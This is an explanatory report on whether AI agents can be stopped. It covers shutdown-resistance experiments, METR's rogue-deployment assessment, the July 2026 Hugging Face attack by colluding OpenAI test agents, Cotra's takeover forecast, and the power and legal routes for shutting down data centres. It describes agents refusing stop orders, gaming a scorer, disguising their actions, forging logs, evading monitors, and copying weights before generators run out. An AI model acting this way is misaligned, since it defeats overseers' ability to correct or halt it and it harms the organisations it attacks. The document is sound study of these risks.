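Song says her team doesn't know why this happens. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training and a real motive to preserve AI systems. Role-playing is especially plausible because the fictional company was called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*. A model whose training data included that scenario might have treated the situation as a similar story. Even if so, the behaviour would not be safe, since a model could also mistake a real emergency for a story.

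The researchers repeated the weight-moving test in two harnesses that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still moved the weights frequently. This is a problem for developers who rely on one AI to watch another. If the watching AI hides the other's misbehavior, nobody notices that anything is wrong, so the first condition for a shutdown isn't met.

### Results for newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) covers a more recent group of models, though some of their developers have already released successors. The researchers took records of AI agents at work, cut them off partway and inserted a message telling the agent to stop. The records came from two sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Seven models, 150 tasks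 or sessions, six kinds of stop message and ten cut-off points in each record made 63,000 tests.

An agent shouldn't obey every shutdown order, since an attacker could have planted one. Biyani and colleagues therefore named a trusted operator and let the agent check a digital signature on the order. They counted the agent as failing if it refused, asked to postpone the shutdown or kept working. Under these conditions, the failure rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

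They also sent stop messages with no means of checking them, and in another test hid false ones in files that the agents read during their work. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Did not stop, order could be checked | Did not stop, order could not be checked | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
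| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient, but the last column shows that almost anyone able to insert text into its files could stop it. Fable 5 obeyed every order it could verify, often ignored those it couldn't, and obeyed only one fake. Some of what was counted as resistance in earlier experiments may have been reasonable suspicion of this kind, but suspicion doesn't explain everything. When the agent had no way to check an order, in 77% of the failures on the two sets of test problems it kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

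Some agents confirmed that an order to stop was genuine and still didn't stop, which accounted for 61% of the failures on SWE-chat. Agents often gave mundane reasons, such as that the task mattered more or was nearly done. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, it wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% early in a task to 6.1% near the end.

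On SWE-chat, GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 never failed to stop. Those sessions are also the hardest to recognise as tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for real use, while the benchmark transcripts scored 0.95 or more. The models are therefore unlikely to have stopped only because they recognised a test, though each model's 3,000 SWE-chat tests reuse the same 50 programming sessions.

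All these agents were pursuing assigned tasks. Biyani and colleagues warn that a model pursuing a harmful goal of its own, picked up in training, might resist shutdown more, and their results do not rule this out.

### Refusing to stop and being able to keep going

*The Law of Stop* points out that when an agent writes "I will not stop", its refusal has no effect unless the harness acts on it. The operator can halt the harness without asking the model. If a company told 10,000 agents to stop and 0.3% carried on, the rate for GPT-5.6-Sol on Terminal-Bench, 30 would still be working. The company could end those 30 processes itself, as long as it knew where they were running.

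The high rates in Palisade's experiment depended on the setup as well as the models. The models could tamper with the shutdown mechanism because it was on the computer they were using. Putting the mechanism out of reach would have cut successful resistance to zero without changing what the models tried to do. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the agents could only say what they would do next, so the results measure only their willingness to resist. Whether a real agent could survive a determined attempt to stop it depends on its skills and on what its operators let it access.

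An AI that is unwilling to be shut down is harder to contain if it can persuade people not to stop it, a danger that also came up in the AI Futures Project's exercise. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried this openly when it argued for another model's right to appeal. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss subtler persuasion, because an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would count as fully compliant.

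## How hard today's AI agents are to stop

In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether the agents that four leading developers were using internally could keep running against the developers' wishes. It judged that the agents could plausibly start a small operation of their own, but that a company determined to shut it down would succeed. Four months later, agents that OpenAI was testing spent days attacking another company before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of finding out.

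### An assessment inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It examines the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which sorts possible AI disasters by whether they involve one. The distinction matters for shutdown because a rogue deployment isn't on the developer's list of running programs, so someone has to find it before it can be stopped. If an agent does harm while doing a job its developer gave it, staff can find the job on that list and end it.

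Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, read their reasoning, and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored them. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

An agent's means are the harmful things it can do. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. Examples are rewriting an existing program and hunting for security flaws. Agents were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which are the skills they would need once people started looking for them.

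METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to look as if they had. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power outside an artificial scenario. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour, which would include many of the shutdown-resistance experiments. It relied more on incidents that companies had reported, publicly or privately, and on cheating in its own tests.

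An AI agent's opportunity to misbehave depends on the safeguards around it. The companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher could plan in private, and monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the scheme almost immediately. The models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to beat the monitors. This conclusion holds only while models need to write down their plans and the company checks what they write.

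METR then judged that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment under the safeguards in place at the time. It also judged that they could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Both of the reassuring answers assume that the company already suspects something, because someone has to open an investigation and managers have to take the threat seriously before they give a shutdown high priority. METR's finding is encouraging about carrying out a shutdown, but it does not show how long a small rogue deployment might run before anyone looked for it. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, because the models were improving so quickly.

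### What the companies could hold back

The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its own non-public information, so a fifth may have taken part and withdrawn. Those that stayed could redact or anonymise material about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also avoided comparing the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

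Despite these concessions, the conclusion that the agents could start a small rogue deployment is fairly safe, because a company has little reason to exaggerate what its agents could get away with. The conclusion that they could not sustain one is less certain, because it depends more on what the companies told METR about their own security, which they had every reason to present favourably. METR stands by both conclusions.

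METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but does not appear to have published a second report by early December. Its recent work is narrower. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR had much fuller access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. None of this work repeats the four-company assessment, whose conclusion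 about robustness applies to models that are now at least nine months old.

### Copies on hidden computers

The agents in that assessment ran on their developers' own machines. In 2024 METR analysed a different danger, in which agents get hold of their own weights, pay for computers with money they have earned or stolen, and copy themselves. It judged that it would be impractical for authorities to find and shut down such agents' hidden computer clusters.

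The argument that AI agents would be hard to stop starts with the number of suitable chips already scattered around the world. Some sellers and rental firms ask customers few questions, and an agent could recruit people to buy hardware or front a fake start-up. If copies of the agent worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, finding one cell would not expose the others. Governments have struggled to eliminate hacker networks and insurgencies organised this way, and an agent would not need superhuman skill to imitate them.

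The counter-argument is that agents become easier to detect as they multiply, because they need more computers, move more money and leave more traces. Preventing the thefts that fund them may be hard, but stopping them from spending the stolen money on computing should be easier.

Rough arithmetic supports both arguments. Just loading a model whose weights fill ten terabytes takes at least 16 servers of a type common in 2024, each with 640 gigabytes of chip memory. With some working memory added, a cell might have 20 servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, they would draw 200 kilowatts, as much as roughly 160 American homes, and that load would be easy to overlook in a commercial building. A thousand such cells would need 160,000 chips and 200 megawatts, and somebody would surely notice purchases that large.

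Authorities might therefore keep rogue agents to a small share of the world's chips and still fail to find the last few. People who think a complete shutdown would be very difficult generally concede that the agents could not compete with a well-resourced company for hardware. The players of the Washington game had to settle by discussion whether a few surviving groups of agents would be dangerous.

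### Who noticed at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of real agents acting outside their operator's control. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards, and the test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The technical report by OpenAI gives the following sequence:

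| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still did not know the significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
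| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert, about activity inside OpenAI | Investigated |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests |
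| 23–29 July | | Shut down the family of models mainly responsible |

Hugging Face detected and contained the breach days before OpenAI knew, according to Stuff's *Experimental AI systems have been going on hacking sprees* (2026). Hugging Face suspected an autonomous AI agent, but it could only shut the intruder out of its own systems. It was up to OpenAI to stop the agents, but OpenAI did not know that they were its own.

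OpenAI stopped the tests 12 days after the agents got back onto the internet. About 11 of those days passed before the alert, and OpenAI then took about one day to investigate, decide and stop the tests. But it had also received an earlier alert, on 27 June, and misjudged it for 23 days. OpenAI's account of its response mentions no attempt by the agents to prevent the shutdown.

The attack had largely faded by the time OpenAI acted. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little that helped them trick the scorer. Limiting the length of each run is therefore a useful safeguard that works even when nobody has noticed a problem.

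But ending a run does not remove what an agent has left behind. After OpenAI rebuilt the crashed service, agents were back on the internet within two days. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier incident and used it to regain administrator access. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three successive groups of agents, each building on what the previous group had left. No agent had to survive for this to happen. Some even took risks that ended their own runs early so that others could learn from the result. An experiment on whether a model resists its own shutdown could therefore have missed the danger.

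Cleaning up took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding a whole cluster of machines. By 23 July they had reports that every job using the main family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version that was getting little use. It seems to have been overlooked rather than hidden. OpenAI needed nine days after stopping the tests to find every version, even though it was working on its own systems with help from outside experts. It says it is developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by the type of agent or task, which suggests that its responders had nothing as good in July.

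The independent investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so this timeline relies largely on the company's own account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticises OpenAI's report for lacking self-reflection, especially about how the company made decisions. OpenAI does acknowledge that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also points out that its commercial products have safeguards that these tests lacked. In a later evaluation, ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise surrounding infrastructure.

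The case gives some support to the idea that large operations get noticed, since the agents' activity crashed a service and set off an alarm. But they were among tens of thousands of other agents that OpenAI had launched for the same tests. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told US senators that companies that automate AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and that people will depend on AI-written explanations to follow what is happening. If a company were running 300,000 agents, a thousand rogue ones would be a third of 1% of them.

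Investigators may also be unable to trust the transcripts they would use to find out what an agent had done. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions. They did this on a small scale, and in the cases observed, they reasoned about fooling the automated scorer.

### Incidents that surfaced later

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations during security tests, according to Ortutay (2026) in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. The runs had ended before Anthropic found the break-ins, so it was too late to stop them.

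Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one of Meta's models, told to hack a fictitious company, broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Irregular, a contractor, had mistakenly let the model reach the internet, and the same mistake led to Anthropic's three cases. Irregular was also running the tests in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. Google confirmed those hacks on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google may have known earlier, so the four-month gap is an upper limit on how long detection took.

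The UK AI Security Institute's case differed because its researchers had deliberately given the models internet access. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* quotes the institute as saying that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol "engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations". This included attempts to trick people into adding malicious code to a public software project. The attempt failed because an outside human administrator did not approve the code, not because of a shutdown. The researchers were not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

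On 24 September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal on 18 June, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of past episodes. By the time they find a problem, it will usually be too late to interrupt it.

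The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the first three disclosures, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute, as one problem. The incidents arose from different failures of control, and none happened in ordinary commercial use. They are therefore weak evidence about the risk from a customer's coding assistant, but better evidence about developers' own testing, where the newest models often run with the fewest safeguards.

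None of these accounts describes staff trying and failing to stop an agent. For current systems, the weak step has been detection, including understanding what an alert means. But these cases can't establish that every rogue operation is easy to stop, because agents that hid well enough to survive a serious search would not have been reported.

### Cotra's forecast and the replies

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, thinks the next such group of agents could be much harder to remove. On 28 August, Cotra (2026) predicted in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company by the end of February 2027.

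The forecast extends a recent trend. Six months before the attack, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved one agent editing a test or opening a forbidden answer file. In July more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra argues that another jump of that size could lead agents to work hard at keeping a secret operation going. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they easily could have.

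She also describes how such a deployment might lead to a takeover. The agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, until the rogue agents controlled its operations and the development of its future models. Unlike the self-copying agents in METR's 2024 analysis, these would not need to leave the company's data centres, so the company could cut the power at any time, but it would not know that it needed to.

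Some readers thought Cotra was predicting a takeover within six months, and objected that the likely means, such as a robot uprising or advanced nanotechnology, would not exist by then. She added an explanation two days later, and one reader concluded that the six-month forecast covered only the first step, the rogue deployment. Cotra had earlier put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control in 2026 at 0.5%.

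Another reader asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on a computer with no connections. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they needed software for their work and got it through a shared internal service, which they then used to reach the internet. OpenAI has since tightened these restrictions. A developer can isolate a dangerous test more thoroughly than OpenAI did, but it can't isolate the agents that write its code in the same way, because they need access to its systems to be useful.

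Another critic, Moody (2026), calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, and one of Cotra's readers suggested that the agents were only trying very hard to complete their tasks. If so, they have less reason to continue once a task is over and are easier to stop. But many of the July agents also helped the group when doing so did not help with their own tasks, so trying to complete those tasks does not fully explain their behavior.

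The forecast is an expert's judgement and does not rest on an established method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) acknowledges that no settled way exists to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Agents able to start a lasting rogue deployment also might not do so. METR could still test part of the forecast by repeating its assessment in early 2027. If agents could not hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by then, Cotra's timing would look too early.

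## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

If a company finds a rogue agent in its own data centre but can't or won't cut the power, the government may want to step in. In October 2026, Brown University political scientist Jeff Colgan and colleagues examined whether US authorities could cut the power, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally. Even if officials managed it, backup generators might keep the agent running.

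### Six steps, with electricity last

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to an out-of-control AI from most to least precise. In the table, a deployer is a business that uses a developer's model, and credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give a program access to other systems.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the agent's activity | Developer or deployer | The agent hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
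| 2. Disconnect the agent from the network voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a disconnection from the network | Companies that carry internet traffic, exchanges where networks meet, the data-centre operator | One missed connection defeats the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
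| 6. Disconnect the facility from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests may have been able to evade monitoring, and that agents have used credentials their operators didn't know about. OpenAI's July agents had created accounts unknown to their operators.

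Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response. The people who have to act also know less about the problem at each later stage. A developer may be able to read an agent's transcripts, but a utility sees only how much electricity a building uses.

### An agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues imagine how a case could reach the last step. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model whose weights are not public and fine-tunes it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on leased machines in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space.

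Step 3 has failed before the agent does anything wrong. The licence sets what the firm may build and sell, but it does not let the developer control the agent or the machines. OpenAI could stop its July agents because they were running on its own systems. The developer in this scenario could perhaps cancel the licence, but the machines would keep running.

Step 2 fails over the following weeks. The agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account. Nobody has a complete list of its access, so nobody can revoke all of it. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond.

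Step 1 fails throughout, because the agent sends the firm falsified logs and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

That leaves the data-centre operator, who would see a tenant that pays its bills and sincerely denies having a problem. Switching off the tenant's machines on an outsider's word could lead to a lawsuit. If the operator refused, step 5 would be hard, because colocation sites attract tenants partly by offering connections to many network companies. Step 6 would cut off the other tenants as well, and would depend on a utility, which might be one of the organisations the agent had broken into.

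In this invented scenario, the developer lost the ability to stop the agent when it signed a contract, which shows how an ordinary commercial arrangement can remove a safeguard.

### How one agent can defeat several steps

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier steps might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act because of commercial or legal concerns, or unable to because the AI is acting autonomously. The system may be compromised, so that its credentials and monitoring work against its operators. Finally, people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

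A capable agent could bring about all four by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. It could also break into the computers that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues therefore treat a simultaneous failure as something an adversary would try to arrange rather than as a matter of chance.

The falsified logs might be enough to do this. They hide the break-ins from the firm's staff, so the firm can tell the data centre in good faith that nothing is wrong, which would make the operator hesitate. If the dispute went to court, the firm's lawyers could offer the same logs as evidence, which would slow down the judge. Investigators would need records that the agent couldn't edit, such as a bank's record of the payments or a network company's measurements of traffic outside the building.

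### Finding the machines

Officials also need to know which building to disconnect. The sites that could run an agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained its model. In the scenario, investigators would find the right address from the lease once they had traced the attacks to the firm. An agent that rented machines under a false name would be harder to find.

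Electricity data would be little help in identifying a rogue agent, because a rack of servers running one can draw the same power as a rack running a permitted agent. Grid operators have trouble supervising even their largest users because they lack assured digital visibility and control over them, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026).

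### How long backup power lasts

A typical data centre has batteries and diesel generators for backup power. When the grid fails, the batteries take over within milliseconds. They usually last only minutes, but the generators generally start in less than a minute and can then power the building for as long as they have fuel. Operators commonly store enough for a day or two and can order more.

Operators choose diesel because it is reliable, stores a lot of energy in a small space and costs less than batteries, as Parvez (2026) explains in *Why Do Data Centers Use Diesel Generators?* A site that draws 50 megawatts needs 2,400 megawatt-hours to run for two days. A litre of diesel generates about four kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the site would need about 600,000 litres, or 20 large tanker loads. Batteries holding the same energy would cost $480 million at an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour.

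If a utility disconnects such a site, the computers might therefore keep running for two days. The police could turn back fuel deliveries to prevent them from running longer, but that wouldn't shorten the two days.

Data centres switch to backup power automatically. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has had at least three mass disconnections since 2024, all after faults on transmission lines. About 70 facilities disconnected from the grid in July 2024, and about 40 switched to their generators in February 2025, according to Awesome Capital's *Data center shutdowns spark grid stability fears* (2026).

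The largest came on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand left the grid after a routine fault, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026). Other accounts put the figure just above 3,000, and ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* says this demand disappeared in about 30 seconds. The data centres used their generators only briefly, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026). Vasquez (2026) reports in *Data Centers Overload Virginia's Grid, and Ratepayers Will Pay for the Backup* that the grid took about ten minutes to recover fully.

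The grid was still working during that event, and the data centres disconnected because their own equipment reacted to the fault. The same equipment would presumably react to a deliberate cut, whether or not an AI wanted it to. Such short events are good evidence that sites switch to backup power quickly, but they don't show how long a site could run without the grid.

Cutting off many data centres at once would be dangerous because power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. Vasquez says that the July disturbance spread across a grid serving an estimated 238 million people. Disconnecting a single 50-megawatt building would remove less than a fiftieth of the demand lost in July.

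*An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes a huge AI data centre with no backup batteries or generators. Its engineers expect the local grid to work 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes without power a year. Cutting the grid connection there would stop the computers at once. But a colocation site like the one in the scenario usually sells uninterrupted power to its tenants, so it is much more likely to have generators.

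Other sites may never connect to the grid. According to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026), Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data centre in West Texas that will run on its own gas-fired power, and Microsoft is developing one of about 2 gigawatts nearby. No utility could disconnect either one, so somebody would have to stop the generators or the gas supply.

The prospect of power cuts may itself lead companies to protect their data centres against them. The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning* reports that the utility Entergy told Amazon it would have to start taking the company's Mississippi data centres off the grid at peak times, and that Amazon then rewired them. The more often utilities use such cuts to manage ordinary shortages, the more reason operators have to make sure that a cut doesn't stop their computers.

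### Existing powers over electricity

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US electricity rules weren't written for situations in which an industrial site needs to be disconnected urgently, or in which something happening autonomously inside a computing facility could threaten people thousands of miles away.

The authorities have some power over data centres' electricity, but it exists to prevent blackouts. By July 2026 the Energy Department had issued six emergency authorisations since May to two grid operators, PJM Interconnection and Southwest Power Pool, which together cover 30 states. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the operators had not yet needed to use them, despite the summer's heatwaves. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that another order in October let a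 grid operator direct large customers onto backup power if necessary.

The department issues such orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which covers temporary connections and deliveries of electricity in an emergency. The emergency can arise from a shortage, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes", so a government lawyer could argue that a rogue AI qualifies. The argument would be a stretch, because the section is about getting electricity to where people need it. A data centre's lawyers would surely challenge an order to switch off a customer's computers.

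Moving a data centre onto backup power also leaves the agent running, though it does free electricity for homes, which is the purpose of the orders. Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies* describes a plan with the same problem, which would force data centres onto their generators when supplies run dangerously low. GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* reports that Texas has gone further, with a law on disconnecting large users when demand is excessive. But disconnecting a site from the grid doesn't turn off its generators either.

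ZURB notes that cuts made to protect the grid usually come with 30 minutes to a few days of warning. This helps an operator prepare its generators, but it would also help an agent that could read the operator's email.

Even the narrower power to manage shortages is contested. In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden during shortages, as Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*. The Data Center Coalition, which represents technology companies and data-centre developers, wants flexible rules because some sites can't switch to backup power as easily or quickly as others, according to the Associated Press. Operators also say they never expected to need their generators to help the grid meet demand. These objections concern shortages, and the industry might respond differently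 to an order to shut down a rogue AI.

AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* advises cities to approve a data centre's energy supply only if they keep the right to reduce or temporarily cut it in an emergency. The institute intends this for heatwaves, and warns that cities may need utilities or state commissions to cooperate. To stop a rogue AI, the right would also have to cover the data centre's generators. The kill-switch bills before Congress do not settle such details. Colgan and colleagues found that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

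### Why a court order is more realistic

If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, which could order the data-centre operator to shut down the facility. They describe cutting grid power as "at best a weak backstop".

The operator is a better target than the utility because it controls the backup power as well as the grid supply. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button that cuts all power, including the batteries. An operator may also be able to switch off one tenant's machines without affecting the others, which a utility can't do from outside the building.

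A US federal judge can act quickly by issuing a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. But the government would need a legal claim and evidence that the attacks came from machines in that building. Heatmap reports that disconnecting a data centre could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

A court order also solves only one of the three problems in the fourth step of the ladder. It can overcome an operator's reluctance, but it has no effect until someone reaches the operator. The building's systems may not respond even to a willing operator if the agent controls them, and staff would then have to open the circuit breakers by hand.

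### When a power cut would still work

Colgan and colleagues think the case for a power cut is strongest in a middle range of danger, where a moderately capable system is running on identifiable machines and no developer can shut down the software. If civilisation were threatened, they expect the government might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Officials would still have to find the machines and deal with the backup generators.

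The agent must also be unable to re-establish itself elsewhere before people detect it and issue the order. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to such agents and acknowledge that some others seem able to move quickly to almost any device.

For example, using invented numbers, an agent has spent two days copying its one terabyte of weights to an outside machine that can run them. If a court then orders the operator to shut down the building and the operator obeys at once, the copying stops after two days. If the utility cuts the grid connection at that point instead, the generators run for two more days, so the agent has up to four days to copy.

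| Speed of the agent's transfer | Time to copy the weights | Operator stops the machines on day 2 | Grid cut on day 2, generators stop on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | Too late | Too late |
| 30 megabits a second | 3 days 2 hours | In time | Too late |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days 6 hours | In time | In time |

All these speeds are slow for a data centre, so a power cut would have to be combined with a strict limit on outgoing data. Disconnecting the building from the network first would also help. The agent could then do little harm to anyone outside while the generators used up their fuel, provided nobody had missed a connection.

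The study's scenario barely meets this condition. Its agent has spent weeks inside a few hundred organisations and is collecting money, so it has had the time and means to set up a copy of itself elsewhere. It might still be unable to move, because a hospital's computers usually can't run a leading model and the weights may be hard to copy. But an agent that can fool its owners for weeks, forge credentials and extort payments could probably rent a server. A power cut is therefore most useful against an agent that is good at deceiving people but is either bad at moving to other computers or not trying to.

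## Stopping an AI that has spread across the world

Shutting down one building does not stop copies of an AI running in other countries. If those copies threatened a catastrophe, the US government might want a way to attack them all at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and AI tools built to fight the rogue system. He concluded that none is likely to be reliable.

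He chose these three because each might work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry it out alone at short notice. He left out missile strikes and microwave weapons, which looked hard to scale up, and local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He has in mind an AI that is embedded in key systems, can survive without human maintainers and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. METR did not think the agents of early 2026 could sustain anything close to this.

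### A nuclear explosion in space

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise proposed high-altitude electromagnetic pulse weapons. These are nuclear warheads that explode high above the Earth and release gamma rays, which knock electrons off air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and they give off a burst of radio energy. This pulse drives high voltages through wires and can burn out the electronics attached to them.

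At its strongest, the first and fastest part of the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. A wire one centimetre long then picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components, and longer wires pick up more. A bigger bomb would barely strengthen the field, which levels off near this point. Buildings weaken the field considerably. Windowless metal walls cut it to a tenth, so the same wire indoors would pick up 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out how much equipment a pulse would destroy is to set one off.

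The warhead generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the full field on the ground. One such explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them, roughly the area of Iceland, receive more than three quarters of the peak strength. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

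0.1 × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

The explosions would have to be spaced out because each one ionises the air, and the next would not work properly until the air recovered. Nobody knows how long recovery takes, and an AI could use the interval to move to regions not yet hit.

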